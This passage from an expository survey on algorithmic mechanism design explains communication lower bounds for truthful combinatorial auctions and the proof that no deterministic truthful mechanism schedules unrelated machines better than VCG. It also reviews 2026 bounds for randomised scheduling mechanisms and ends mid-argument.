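In the communication model, a bidder who knows her menu needs only m bits to name her choice. Finding out which menu she faces is harder, because it depends on the other bidders' valuations. In *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, Dobzinski defines the taxation complexity of a mechanism as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different menus a bidder might face, which is the number of bits needed to identify her menu. When bidders have general or subadditive valuations, a truthful mechanism must use at least this many bits of communication.

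The proof uses the fact that each message in a conversation depends only on the sender's own valuation and the earlier messages. So if two combinations of valuations for Ada and Ben lead to the same conversation, pairing Ada's valuation from one with Ben's from the other also leads to that conversation.

Suppose Ben's menu is either "the item for 3" or "the item for 5", depending on Ada's valuation, and Ben ends every conversation with a bit that is 1 if he made a profit and 0 if not. The bit is 0 when his value and the price are both 3, and also when both are 5. If these two conversations were identical, the same conversation would also take place when Ben's value is 5 and the price is 3. But he would then gain 2, so the bit would be 1. The two menus therefore require different conversations.

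The same argument works with many items. Dobzinski gives Ben a valuation equal to the price list, so he makes no profit on any bundle. A mechanism that exchanges b bits allows at most $2^b$ conversations, which limits the number of menus. This version of the proof needs one extra bit at the end, which a more careful version avoids.

The argument requires the price list to be a possible valuation, which is not always true for gross-substitutes bidders. When both bidders have gross-substitutes valuations, VCG needs only polynomially many bits. But each of Ada's possible valuations gives Ben a different menu, and she has so many that identifying the menu takes exponentially many bits. The fast protocol finds Ben's best bundle without working out his whole menu. On a richer domain, the same protocol would not be truthful.

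For three or more bidders, Dobzinski also shows that all but one of them can work out the remaining bidder's entire menu, using a number of bits polynomial in the number the mechanism uses. On rich domains, if a truthful auction is fast, a bidder's menu can therefore be learned quickly. To prove that no fast truthful auction has a certain guarantee, it is enough to show that any truthful auction with that guarantee has some bidder whose menu cannot be learned quickly.

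In a truthful mechanism with two bidders, Ada's valuation alone determines Ben's menu, and his determines hers, so each can announce the other's menu at the same time. A fast truthful mechanism therefore gives an equally good protocol in which each bidder sends a single message without hearing the other's. Any limit on such protocols is also a limit on fast truthful mechanisms.

Ron and colleagues recount that in 2020, Assadi and others used this shortcut to prove the first gap between truthful and ordinary methods in the communication model. For two XOS bidders, an ordinary protocol guarantees 3/4 of the highest total value, but no fast truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 0.746. This gap does not carry over to three XOS bidders, for whom even ordinary protocols guarantee only about 0.70.

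### A gap for three bidders

Ron and colleagues found the first gap between truthful mechanisms and ordinary protocols for more than two bidders. They consider three bidders, each either subadditive or single-minded. A single-minded bidder wants one particular set of items and gets no value from a bundle that lacks any of them. An ordinary protocol guarantees half of the highest total value, but a deterministic truthful mechanism that guarantees more than $(\sqrt3-1)/2 \approx 0.366$ of that value needs a number of bits exponential in roughly √m/log m.

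Suppose Ada is single-minded and wants a set S, while Ben and Cleo are subadditive and could get a total value of 100 from the right division of the items. Let the price of S on Ada's menu be 36.6. There are two ways in which this price can lead to a poor result:

- Ben and Cleo may need the items in S. If Ada values S at slightly more than 36.6, she buys it, and the total value is about 36.6 instead of 100.
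- Ben and Cleo may need only items outside S. If Ada values S at slightly less than 36.6, she buys nothing. The best total value would be about 136.6, but Ben and Cleo get only about 50, because no fast protocol can guarantee two subadditive bidders more than half of their best total.

The share is 0.366 in both cases. A lower price makes the first case worse and a higher price makes the second worse, so doing better requires a price for S that depends on whether Ben and Cleo need S. The proof makes this true of exponentially many sets at once, so Ada's menu must contain an exponential amount of information.

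In a simplified version, there are K ways of dividing the items into four cells, where K is exponential in m. Ben has a favourite cell in each division. He values that cell at ℓ − 1, the remaining items together at 1 and all the items together at ℓ, where ℓ is large. A string of K digits from 1 to 4 lists his favourites, and another string lists Cleo's.

Suppose S consists of cells 1 and 2 in one of the divisions. Ben and Cleo need S if they favour cells 1 and 2, but not if they favour cells 3 and 4. The argument above, with Ada's value for S set to about 0.73ℓ, shows that her menu must differ between these two situations if the mechanism guarantees more than 0.366.

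Suppose Ben and Cleo have identical strings when they work out Ada's menu. Four such strings that have 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively in the same position cannot all lead to the same conversation. If they did, the conversation would also be the same when Ben has the string with a 1 and Cleo the one with a 2, and when Ben has the string with a 3 and Cleo the one with a 4. Ada's menu would then be the same in both situations, which is impossible.

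The strings that share a conversation therefore use at most three different digits in each position, so at most $3^K$ strings can share one conversation. There are $4^K$ strings in total, so there are at least $(4/3)^K$ conversations, and at least one of them is at least 0.4K bits long.

Ron and colleagues present this version as a failed proof. Its gap is that when Ada buys nothing, the mechanism may already have determined the set S she wants. Ben and Cleo could then compare their favourite cells in that one division and split the items almost perfectly, instead of getting only half. The full proof hides many further divisions inside S and inside the rest of the items, so Ben and Cleo can work out from S which items they need but not how to share them.

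For three bidders, the limit is close to the best possible, because a second-price auction that sells all the items as one bundle is truthful and fast and guarantees a third of the highest total value. The gap holds for any number of bidders up to order log m, but not for much larger numbers. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* that with many bidders of both kinds, ordinary algorithms also cannot guarantee much more than a third, which is below 0.366. They still consider the method the most promising route to a limit for many bidders.

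### A stricter definition of truthfulness

In an auction with several rounds, bidders can react to each other's messages. The definition of truthfulness used so far requires honesty to be a bidder's best strategy whenever the other bidders act in line with some valuation. A stricter definition requires honesty to be best however the others act, even if, for example, Ben rewards Ada for one opening message and punishes her for another in a way that no valuation of his could explain.

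Under the stricter definition, Qiu proves much stronger limits. Fast deterministic mechanisms for general bidders can guarantee at most a share of order $\log m/m$, and a known mechanism achieves this. For gross-substitutes bidders, the share is at most of order $(\log m/m)^{1/7}$, even though VCG is fast, exact and truthful for them under the usual definition. A limit under the stricter definition can thus overstate how much ordinary truthfulness reduces the share that fast mechanisms can guarantee.

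Qiu notes that, under the usual definition, the limit of log m/m for general bidders applies to maximal-in-range mechanisms and also to mechanisms that use only value queries or must run in polynomial time.

### When the distributions are known

The designer has more freedom if each agent's type is drawn independently from a known distribution and honesty only has to be best on average over the other agents' types. Because those types are random, an algorithm gives an agent a lottery over outcomes for each report the agent could make. The designer can then change which lottery each type gets.

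In the earlier example, an agent with types r, s and t got the outcomes a, b and c under a rule that no prices could support. Suppose the three types are equally likely, and let a, b and c now stand for the lotteries that an algorithm gives them. The designer can run the algorithm as if a report of r were s, a report of s were t, and a report of t were r. Each type then gets a lottery it values at 2 instead of 1, and honesty is optimal even without payments. The algorithm still receives each report a third of the time, so on average nothing changes for the other agents.

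In general, the designer chooses the reassignment with the highest total value for the agent's types. No cycle of exchanges can improve it, so it is cyclically monotone and, by Rochet's theorem, has supporting prices. The reassignment cannot lower the agents' expected total value. The method is difficult to apply in practice because the designer can only estimate the lotteries by running the algorithm many times. According to Babaioff and colleagues, a line of work that ended with a 2021 paper by Dughmi, Hartline, Kleinberg and Niazadeh shows how to convert any fast algorithm for total value into a truthful-on-average mechanism with a comparable result, even if agents have several private numbers.

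Having several private numbers is therefore not enough to make fast truthful mechanisms worse than ordinary algorithms. The difficulty arises when honesty must be best for every combination of reports, because reassigning one agent's reports leaves the others unaffected only on average. For a particular combination, replacing r with s can change what another agent gets and violate that agent's truthfulness conditions. With one private number per agent, designers have usually found a monotone algorithm that avoids such conflicts, and the only known gap on a single-crossing domain uses an artificial objective.

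Known distributions also help when honesty must be each bidder's best choice whatever the others report, if the guarantee on total value need only hold on average. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier showed that a seller who knows the distributions can post a price for each item, let XOS bidders buy in turn, and expect at least half of the highest total value. Each price is half of the item's expected contribution to the best allocation. Rubinstein and Singla get arbitrarily close to this guarantee without knowing the distributions, using on the order of log log m samples from each one. No method can guarantee more than half when bidders arrive one at a time, even with a single item and honest bidders.

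## Why can no deterministic mechanism schedule tasks better than VCG?

For fast truthful auctions, the proven limits are still far from what the best known mechanisms achieve. For scheduling on unrelated machines, researchers have found the exact limit, again without characterising all truthful mechanisms.

In 1999, Nisan and Ronen posed the problem of minimising the makespan and showed that VCG's schedule never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule for n machines. They conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor. Christodoulou and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2023.

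The factor n is due entirely to truthfulness, not to limits on computing time. An algorithm that knows the true processing times can find the best schedule if it runs long enough, and a fast one can always get within a factor of 2 of the best, as Giannakopoulos, Hammerl and Poças (2020) recount in *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling*.

### How far VCG falls short

Suppose there are four machines and four tasks, and each task takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 1.01 hours on any other machine. VCG gives every task to its fastest machine, so machine 1 works for 4 hours. If each machine did one task, all four would finish within 1.01 hours. The ratio of VCG's finishing time to the shortest possible time approaches 4 as the difference in speed shrinks, and with n machines and n tasks it approaches n.

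With n machines, VCG's makespan is at most n times the best possible. In the best schedule, no machine works longer than the makespan, so the machines' working times add up to at most n times the makespan. VCG minimises this sum, so no machine works longer than that under VCG, even if it does every task. If there are only m tasks, fewer than the number of machines, the ratio is at most m, because no task takes longer on its fastest machine than the best makespan.

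### The limit for two machines

The basic tool is the rule that a machine keeps the same tasks if it reports shorter times for those tasks and longer times for all others. Weak monotonicity requires this because, if the allocation changed, multiplying each task's change in time by its change in allocation and adding the products would give a positive sum.

Suppose two machines each need 1 hour for a shared task. Each machine also has its own task, which takes it no time but would take the other machine a million hours. A mechanism with a reasonable approximation ratio gives each machine its own task, and it must give the shared task to one of them, say machine 1.

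Suppose machine 1 now reports 1 hour for its own task and 0.99 hours for the shared one. It must still do its own task, because the other machine would take far too long, so that task adds nothing to the sum. The shared task has become shorter, so machine 1 keeps it and works for 1.99 hours. If machine 2 did the shared task instead, both would finish in 1 hour. Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 brings the ratio as close to 2 as we like, so no truthful mechanism for two machines has a ratio below 2, and VCG achieves 2. Dobzinski and Shaulker present Nisan and Ronen's proof in this form.

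### Why the early steps were small

For more machines, the proven limit stayed close to 2 for two decades.

| Year | Authors | No ratio below | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nisan and Ronen | 2 | 2 |
| 2007 | Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 3 |
| 2007 | Koutsoupias and Vidali | 2.618 | growing number |
| 2020 | Giannakopoulos and colleagues | 2.755 | growing number |
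| 2020 | Dobzinski and Shaulker | 3 | growing number |
| 2020 | Christodoulou and colleagues | 1 + √(n−1) | n |
| 2023 | Christodoulou and colleagues | n | n |

The proof of the 2.618 lower bound shows why the early improvements were so small. Machine 1 can do every shared task, and each shared task has one other machine that can do it, slower by a factor of *a*. The shared tasks take machine 1 times of 1/*a*, 1/*a*², 1/*a*³ and so on, and take the other machines 1, 1/*a*, 1/*a*² and so on. Each machine also has its own task that takes it no time, as in the proof for two machines.

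If the mechanism gives all the shared tasks to machine 1 and there are many of them, its work adds up to almost

$$\frac1a + \frac1{a^2} + \frac1{a^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{a-1}.$$

The other machines could have finished these tasks in 1 hour. Raising machine 1's time for its own task to 1 hour gives a ratio of almost 1 + 1/(a−1).

Otherwise, some shared task goes to the slower machine. Let task j be the first such task. Suppose we lower machine 1's times to zero for all the tasks it has. Machine 1 keeps them and still doesn't get task j. The best schedule now takes 1/aʲ hours, by giving task j to machine 1 and the later tasks to the others. The slower machine takes a times as long for task j, and if we raise the time for its own task to 1/aʲ hours, the ratio is 1 + a.

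The mechanism must produce at least one of these results, so the proof gives its strongest lower bound when a equals 1/(a−1). Then a is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and both ratios are about 2.618.

In the second case, the later tasks must be short enough for the other machines to finish them within 1/aʲ hours. The times therefore have to shrink geometrically, so machine 1's total work stays bounded however many machines there are.

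Giannakopoulos and colleagues added a second adjustable number and found its best value exactly, so their construction can't give a lower bound above 2.755. It gives 2.618 with four machines and 2.711 with five. Dobzinski and Shaulker added further groups of tasks and proved lower bounds arbitrarily close to 3.

Researchers had already proved the full lower bound of n under extra assumptions. Ashlagi and others proved it for anonymous mechanisms, and Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite proofs for mechanisms that satisfy strong monotonicity and for those that add up separate payments for each task. Nobody knew how to prove it without such assumptions.

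### Only two machines for each task

With three or more machines, the basic tool is not enough, because the machines whose times stay fixed may exchange tasks. In their 2020 proof, Christodoulou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing inputs in which only two machines can do each task in a reasonable time, so a task that one of them loses goes to the other.

Such an input can be drawn as a graph, with machines as points and each task as a line between the two machines that can do it. Tasks that join the same two machines are parallel. The graph is a star if every task joins one machine, the root, to one of the others, the leaves. The tasks assigned to the root then determine the whole allocation, because each remaining task must go to its leaf.

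The 2020 proof uses a star, in which each task can go only to a fixed root machine or to one leaf machine, with many parallel tasks for each leaf. It gives a lower bound of 1 + √(n−1), and no input of this kind can give a higher one, because a truthful mechanism that knows the root in advance can avoid overloading it. Suppose there are ten machines, the best schedule takes 1 hour, and the mechanism gives the root a task only if the root needs less than a third of the leaf's time. The tasks that the best schedule gives to the nine leaves take them at most 9 hours in total, so the root spends less than 3 hours on any of these it receives, plus at most 1 hour on tasks the best schedule also gives it. A leaf spends at most 3 hours on tasks that the best schedule gives to the root, plus at most 1 hour on the rest. No machine therefore works for more than 4 hours, which is 1 + √9 times the best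 schedule.

- The root does at most 1 hour of work that the best schedule also gives it. The rest of its tasks would take the nine leaves at most 9 hours in total, so they take the root less than 3. It works for less than 4 hours.
- A leaf does at most 1 hour of work that the best schedule also gives it. Its other tasks would take the root at most 1 hour, so they take the leaf at most 3. It also works for at most 4 hours.

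The ratio on these inputs is therefore at most 1 + √9 = 4. A proof of a larger lower bound cannot fix the root in advance. The 2023 proof starts with a clique, in which many parallel tasks join every pair of machines, and its choice of root depends on the mechanism's thresholds.

### A machine with high thresholds

Take three machines. For a task that machines i and j can do, the boundary function $\psi_{ij}(z)$ is the time below which machine i gets the task when machine j reports z and all other reports stay fixed. Under VCG, $\psi_{ij}(z) = z$.

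The goal of the proof is to find a root whose thresholds for its two tasks add up to at least 2z when each leaf needs z hours for its task. If the root reports times just below both thresholds and gets both tasks, it works for about 2z hours, while the leaves could have finished the tasks in z hours.

A mechanism can lower one machine's thresholds only by raising another's. Suppose machine 1 gets the tasks it shares with machine 2 only if it needs less than half of machine 2's time, so $\psi_{12}(z) = z/2$. Machine 2 then gets them if it needs less than twice machine 1's time, so $\psi_{21}(z) = 2z$. These thresholds add up to 2.5z, compared with 2z under VCG. If the factor is λ instead of 1/2, the sum is (λ + 1/λ)z, which is never less than 2z. If all thresholds are proportional in this way, the six thresholds of the three pairs of machines add up to at least 6z. Each threshold belongs to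 one of the three possible roots, so at least one root has thresholds that add up to 2z or more.

Thresholds that are not proportional can fall short at a particular z. If machine 1 gets a task when its time is less than the square of machine 2's, machine 2 gets it when its time is less than the square root of machine 1's. At z = ½ the two thresholds add up to 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96, which is less than 2z = 1. At z = ¼ they add up to 0.56, which is more than 2z = 0.5. (The square rule has an unbounded ratio, but a rule with a bounded ratio can behave in the same way for part of the range.)

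The shortfall at some values of z cannot outweigh the excess at others, because

$$\int_0^1 \psi_{ij}(z)\,dz + \int_0^1 \psi_{ji}(z)\,dz \;\ge\; 1.$$

This is a case of Young's inequality. If we plot $\psi_{ij}$ as a curve, the first integral is the area below it. Since $\psi_{ji}$ is the inverse of $\psi_{ij}$, the second integral is the area to the left of the curve. Together the two areas cover the unit square.

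The average of 2z between 0 and 1 is also 1. On average over z, each pair's thresholds are therefore at least as high as under VCG. If every root's thresholds added up to less than (n−1)z at every z, the total over all pairs would fall below this average. So there must be a root i and a time z with

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\psi_{ij}(z) \;\ge\; (n-1)\,z.$$

This argument treats $\psi_{ij}$ as a single function for each pair, but the threshold for one task can depend on the reports for every other task. The proof handles this with a large number of parallel tasks. At the start, each task takes no time on one of its two machines and a random time of up to about 1 hour on the other. The best makespan is then zero, and the other tasks still add nothing to it if the proof later changes the times for a few tasks.

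If we fix everything except two parallel tasks, the other tasks add nothing to the best makespan, so the rule for these two tasks must itself have a bounded ratio. By the classification for two machines and two tasks, the rule must then be task-independent. The threshold for a task therefore doesn't depend on the reports for its parallel tasks, except at points where the threshold jumps. A threshold that never falls can jump at only countably many points, so random times avoid the jumps.

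Each task may still have its own threshold function. The proof rounds all thresholds to multiples of a small number ε, which leaves finitely many possible functions. With enough parallel tasks, many must therefore have the same rounded function. Among those tasks, the random times include every combination that the averaging argument needs. With three machines and ε = 0.1, the proof allows for 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, different pairs of rounded functions, and it needs many more parallel tasks than that.

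### The box

The proof now has a root with high thresholds, but each threshold applies when the root's times for its other tasks are zero, so the root might not keep all the tasks if all its times rise at once.

Suppose machine 2 needs 1 hour for task a and machine 3 needs 1 hour for task b. Machine 1 is the root, and its thresholds are 1.2 hours for a and 0.8 hours for b. A mechanism can produce these thresholds by paying the root 1.2 for a, 0.8 for b and 2 for both, or by paying it 0.7 for a, 0.3 for b and 1.5 for both. The drawings, which are not to scale, show which tasks the root gets for each report.

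```
Payments 1.2, 0.8 and 2         Payments 0.7, 0.3 and 1.5

time for b                      time for b
|           |                   |      |
|     a     |   none            |  a   |    none
|           |                   |      |
|-----------+---------          |------\
|           |                   |       \
|   both    |    b              | both   \
|           |                   |         \----------
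|           |                   |          |   b
+--------------------           +--------------------
          time for a                      time for a
```

If the root reports 1.19 hours for a and 0.79 for b, the first mechanism gives it both tasks. The root works for 1.98 hours, while the leaves could have finished in 1 hour. The second mechanism would pay the root only 1.5 for 1.98 hours of work, so the root does neither task and the leaves finish in 1 hour. A star is a box if the root gets all of the star's tasks when it reports a time just below the threshold for each.

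The Box Theorem states that if the mechanism has a ratio of at most n and there are enough parallel tasks, almost every star is a box. For three machines, the proof uses two parallel tasks a and a′ that the root shares with machine 2, and two parallel tasks b and b′ that it shares with machine 3. Choosing one task from each pair gives four stars. Christodoulou and colleagues assume that all four have a cut corner, as in the second drawing, and derive a contradiction, so at least one of the stars is a box.

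Machines 1 and 3 share both b and b′, so the classification applies to this pair once the root's time for a is fixed. If the rule for the pair were task-independent at two values of that time where the diagonal border applies, the root's time for b′ would not affect the diagonal border of a and b between those values. A root that needs no time for b would then keep a, however long it needed for b′. But the star of a and b′ also has a cut corner, so the root must lose a if it needs long enough for b′. The rule can therefore be task-independent for at most one value where the diagonal border applies.

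For the other values, the classification implies that the mechanism is an affine minimiser, so its thresholds change linearly with machine 3's time. As machine 3's reported time for b falls, the diagonal border moves towards the horizontal axis without changing slope, and it reaches the axis before that time falls to zero.

Applying the same argument to a and a′ shows that the border also moves in a straight line when machine 2's time for a falls. As that time approaches zero, the border approaches the corner where both of the root's times are zero. The mechanism then does not give a and b to the root, even when the root could do both in almost no time. Machine 3 still needs a fixed, positive time for b, so the ratio is unbounded, which is a contradiction.

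The root's time for a is not zero in this argument, so the proof needs the two-machine classification that assumes nothing about the ratio.

If at least one star in every such group of four is a box, nearly all stars are. Each star pairs a task shared with machine 2 with a task shared with machine 3, so we can treat the stars that are not boxes as the edges of a graph, with machine 2's tasks on the left and machine 3's on the right. No two tasks on the left can both be joined to the same two tasks on the right, because none of those four stars would be a box. A standard result in graph theory limits the number of edges in such a graph. With ℓ parallel tasks for each leaf, the share of stars that are not boxes is at most 2/√ℓ, which is 2% for ℓ = 10,000.

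For more machines, the proof adds one leaf at a time. With three leaves, the reports for which the root gets all three tasks form a three-dimensional block. If the corresponding region for each pair of tasks is already a box, the block is either a full box or a box with one corner cut off by a slanted plane.

The proof then compares one of the three tasks with a parallel one. If the rule for these two tasks is task-independent, replacing the first with the second gives a star that is a box. If the thresholds are straight lines, lowering the leaf's time moves the slanted cut down to a face of the block. This cuts the corner off the box formed by the other two tasks, which contradicts the earlier result for stars with two leaves. Another kind of rule can occur with only a limited number of parallel tasks, because otherwise a single leaf would have to do too many of them. Almost every star with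 three leaves is therefore a box, and the same step works for stars with four or more leaves.

### From n − 1 to n

The many parallel tasks therefore include a star that is a box and whose thresholds add up to at least about (n−1)z. The root gets all the star's tasks at those thresholds and works for about (n−1)z hours, while the leaves could have finished in z hours. This gives a ratio of n − 1, or 2 for three machines.

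The last step repeats the proof for two machines. Each machine already has a task of its own that takes it no time and that no other machine can do in a reasonable time. The root now reports z hours for its own task and slightly shorter times for the tasks in the star. It must still do its own task, and it keeps the others because it reported shorter times for them.

In the example with thresholds of 1.2 and 0.8, the root might report 1.18 hours for a, 0.78 for b and 1 hour for its own task. It then works for 2.96 hours, but the three machines could have finished in 1 hour if each leaf had done its task. As the reports approach the thresholds, the ratio of these times approaches 3, which is what VCG guarantees. The same steps give a ratio of n for n machines, so the limit holds even if only two machines can do each task.

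### What the proof leaves unknown

Christodoulou and colleagues recall that, before the 2020 result, many researchers believed progress on the conjecture would require a better description of all truthful mechanisms for n machines. The 2023 proof needs only weak monotonicity, the classification for two machines and two tasks, and a huge number of parallel tasks. It applies the classification only to pairs of parallel tasks, where both machines are known.

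The proof finds a bad input for every mechanism, but it reveals very little about what a mechanism does on other inputs. The Box Theorem comes closest to a description. If a mechanism has a ratio of at most n, then in almost every star the root keeps all its tasks as long as its time for each one is below that task's own threshold, as if the mechanism handled each task separately. The theorem applies to stars chosen from many parallel tasks, where each task takes no time on one of its two machines. On other inputs, a mechanism could still link tasks in ways that nobody has described. The proof also leaves open whether any mechanism that differs substantially from VCG achieves a ratio of n for three or more machines.

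The result also gives little information about small numbers of tasks, because the block-by-block argument needs more than (5n/ν)²ⁿ parallel tasks for each leaf, where ν is a very small number. For three machines and three tasks, Dobzinski and Shaulker proved in 2020 that no truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2.2055, and they knew of none with a ratio below 3. With a fourth task, the lower bound rises to 2.41. Christodoulou and colleagues noted in 2020 that their type of input needs at least on the order of $n^{3/2}$ tasks, because with fewer tasks there are truthful mechanisms with a ratio below √(n−1).

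The limit of n also depends on allowing every non-negative processing time. If each time can take only one of two publicly known values, Lavi and Swamy's mechanism has a ratio of 2, and no truthful mechanism has a ratio below 1.1. Anastasiadis and colleagues cite two other results that relax the worst case. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou found that if processing times are random and meet assumptions of independence and symmetry, VCG's ratio grows only as fast as log n / log log n. Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan's mechanism uses predictions of the processing times. Its ratio is bounded by a constant if the predictions are accurate, and grows at most in proportion to n if they are wrong.

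## How much does randomisation help in scheduling?

The argument for the deterministic limit of 2 for two machines relies on one machine getting all of a shared 1-hour task as well as an hour of its own work. If the mechanism instead tosses a fair coin to assign the shared task, that machine's expected working time is about 1.5 hours, so the same argument gives a limit of 1.5.

Nisan and Ronen asked in 1999 how much randomisation can lower the ratio for n machines. For more than two decades, a constant ratio seemed possible. Three papers from November 2026 show that the ratio cannot fall below (n+1)/2, about half the deterministic limit.

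### Coins and split tasks

A universally truthful mechanism draws a deterministic truthful mechanism at random, independently of the reports, so machines have no reason to lie even if they know which one was drawn. Truthfulness in expectation is weaker and requires only that honest reporting maximise each machine's expected utility. Some mechanisms satisfy it without being mixtures of deterministic truthful ones.

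A fractional mechanism uses no randomness but may split tasks among machines. A machine that gets 30% of a 10-hour task works on it for 3 hours.

Any mechanism that is truthful in expectation can be converted into a fractional one. If a machine had a 30% chance of getting a task, it now gets 30% of the task, and each machine is paid its expected payment. Each report now gives a machine a utility equal to its expected utility before, so reporting truthfully is still optimal.

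The new makespan is the highest expected working time of any machine, which is never more than the original expected makespan. For example, suppose two tasks each take 1 hour on either of two machines, and the original mechanism tosses a separate coin for each task. Each machine works for 1 hour on average, but half the time one machine gets both tasks, so the expected makespan is 1.5 hours. After the conversion, each machine works for exactly 1 hour, so the makespan is 1 hour.

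A lower bound for fractional mechanisms therefore applies to both kinds of randomised mechanism, provided the bound is relative to the best schedule that keeps tasks whole. This condition matters because splitting tasks can also shorten the best schedule. For example, a task that takes 1 hour on either of two machines takes half an hour if they share it. The November papers all use the best whole-task schedule for comparison.

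### The bounds before and after 2026

| Mechanisms | Lower bound before 2026 | Lower bound, September 2026 | Lower bound, November 2026 | Best ratio before 2026 | Best ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universally truthful | 2 − 1/n | 0.086(n − 1) | (n+1)/2 | 0.837n | (n+1)/2 + 2√(n ln n) + 2 |
| Truthful in expectation | 2 − 1/n | none new | (n+1)/2 | (n+5)/2 | (n+1)/2 for n ≥ 7 |
| Fractional | 2 − 1/n | none new | (n+1)/2 | (n+1)/2 | (n+1)/2 |

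With ten machines, the old lower bound was 1.9 and the new one is 5.5.

The September result, by Anastasiadis and colleagues, gave the first lower bound that grows with n. They extended the Box Theorem to deterministic mechanisms with any finite ratio and measured how such mechanisms perform on random inputs. If every deterministic mechanism does badly on average over these inputs, every random mixture of them does badly on at least one input. The constant in their bound is 3/2 − √2, or about 0.086, so the bound exceeds 2 − 1/n only from 24 machines upwards. It applies to mixtures that use a discrete probability distribution, but not to mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation.

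The November papers are by Anastasiadis and colleagues again, Wang and colleagues, and Li (2026, *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*). All three prove a bound of (n+1)/2 for fractional mechanisms or mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, so the bound also holds for universally truthful mechanisms.

### Mechanisms that achieve about half

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács had already found a fractional mechanism with a ratio of (n+1)/2. It gives each machine a share of each task proportional to 1/t², where t is the machine's time for that task. If two machines need 1 and 2 hours, they get 4/5 and 1/5 of the task. Each machine's share depends only on the times for that task and falls as its own time rises, so suitable payments make the mechanism truthful.

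Take a task that the best schedule gives to a machine that needs b hours for it. Another machine, which needs a hours, gets a share of at most b²/(a² + b²) and spends at most

$$a\cdot\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2} \;=\; b\cdot\frac{ab}{a^2+b^2} \;\le\; \frac b2$$

hours on it. If the best schedule takes 1 hour, a machine therefore spends at most half an hour on the tasks that the schedule gives to each of the other n − 1 machines, and at most 1 hour on its own. The total is 1 + (n−1)/2 = (n+1)/2.

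A randomised mechanism can use these shares as probabilities, but it also has to control how often a machine gets several long tasks at once. Anastasiadis and colleagues draw a random number for each machine and task, multiply it by t², and give the task to the machine with the smallest product. If the numbers come from an exponential distribution, the probabilities are proportional to 1/t². For any fixed draw, a machine that gets a task would still get it if it reported a shorter time, so the mechanism is universally truthful. Only machines that need at most twice the shortest time can get the task, so an unlucky draw cannot give it to a very slow one.

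Random fluctuations add at most 2√(n ln n) + 2 to the ratio, so the guarantee for 100 machines is about 95. It improves on 0.837n only above roughly 200 machines.

Li uses almost the same probabilities but correlates the draws. In the example with two 1-hour tasks, the mechanism can toss one coin to decide which machine gets which task, so the tasks never go to the same machine. In general, Li lists each machine's possible tasks from longest to shortest, lays their probabilities end to end, and cuts the list into slots that each have a total probability of 1. The machine then gets at most one task from each slot, so its working time can vary by at most the length of its longest possible task.

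The remaining fluctuation need not raise the ratio above (n+1)/2. If one machine is nearly always the last to finish, the expected makespan is close to that machine's expected working time, which is at most (n+1)/2 times the best makespan. If several machines each have a substantial chance of finishing last, their expected working times cannot all be that high, which offsets the increase in expected makespan from the fluctuation. The argument works for eight or more machines, and a finer version covers seven.

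### The lower bound when tasks are independent

Researchers had also known for years that no task-independent mechanism does better than (n+1)/2. Suppose each pair of the n machines has its own task, which takes either of them 1 hour and every other machine far longer. The two machines' shares of that task add up to 1. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so at least one machine's shares over its n − 1 pairs add up to (n−1)/2 or more.

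We make this machine the root of a star containing its n − 1 tasks and add a 1-hour task that only the root can do. If each task is allocated independently of the others, the root's shares do not change when the tasks appear together, so the root works for at least 1 + (n−1)/2 hours. The best schedule gives each shared task to its leaf and takes 1 hour.

A general mechanism can link the tasks, for example by giving the root half of each task when they appear separately but much less when they appear together. The November papers show that such links cannot improve the ratio.

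### Why the conditions of two machines are stronger together

Suppose two tasks must be divided between machines 1 and 2. Machine 1 needs $t_1$ and $t_2$ hours for them, and machine 2 needs $s_1$ and $s_2$. The proof by Anastasiadis and colleagues first ensures that a task which at least one machine can do in no time never affects how the mechanism divides the other tasks. We call this the zero condition.

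The zero condition and the truthfulness of machine 1 still allow the allocation of one task to depend on the machines' times for the other. Suppose the mechanism never splits a task and offers machine 1 a payment of $s_1 + c$ for task 1 alone, $s_2 + c$ for task 2 alone, and $s_1 + s_2 + c$ for both, where $c$ is the smaller of $s_1$ and $s_2$. This menu does not depend on machine 1's report, so machine 1 has no reason to lie. If either machine needs no time for task 2, machine 1 gets task 1 exactly when $t_1 < s_1$, as the zero condition requires.

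Machine 2, however, would lie. Let machine 1 need 2.4 hours for task 1 and 10 for task 2.

- If machine 2 reports 2.1 and 0.2 hours, machine 1 can earn 2.3 for task 1 and refuses it, so machine 2 does both tasks.
- If machine 2 reports 2 and 0.5 hours, machine 1 can earn 2.5 for task 1 and accepts it, so machine 2 does only task 2.

Machine 2 loses task 1 by reporting a shorter time for it, although it does task 2 in both cases. This violates weak monotonicity.

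The separation lemma shows that every link of this kind fails for one machine or the other, even if the mechanism can split tasks. Let $V(t_1, t_2)$ be the utility that machine 1 loses when its times rise from zero to $t_1$ and $t_2$, which Anastasiadis and colleagues call its disutility. By the convex-utility form of truthfulness, the slope of $V$ in the direction of $t_1$ is $x_1$, machine 1's share of task 1. Likewise, the slope of machine 2's disutility $W$ in the direction of $s_1$ is machine 2's share of the task, $1 - x_1$.

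Next, measure how much the tasks interact for machine 1:

$$A = V(t_1,t_2) - V(t_1,0) - V(0,t_2).$$

If the tasks do not affect each other, A is zero. Let B be the same expression for machine 2. A is zero whenever $t_1$ or $t_2$ is zero, and B is zero whenever $s_1$ or $s_2$ is zero.

Let $x_1^0$ be machine 1's share of task 1 when task 2 takes neither machine any time. By the zero condition, $x_1^0$ is also its share when task 2 takes only one of the machines no time. Therefore

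$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t_1} = x_1 - x_1^0, \qquad \frac{\partial B}{\partial s_1} = (1-x_1) - (1-x_1^0) = -\frac{\partial A}{\partial t_1}.$$

Whatever machine 1 gains in its share of task 1, machine 2 loses. The same relation holds for task 2, with $t_2$ and $s_2$.

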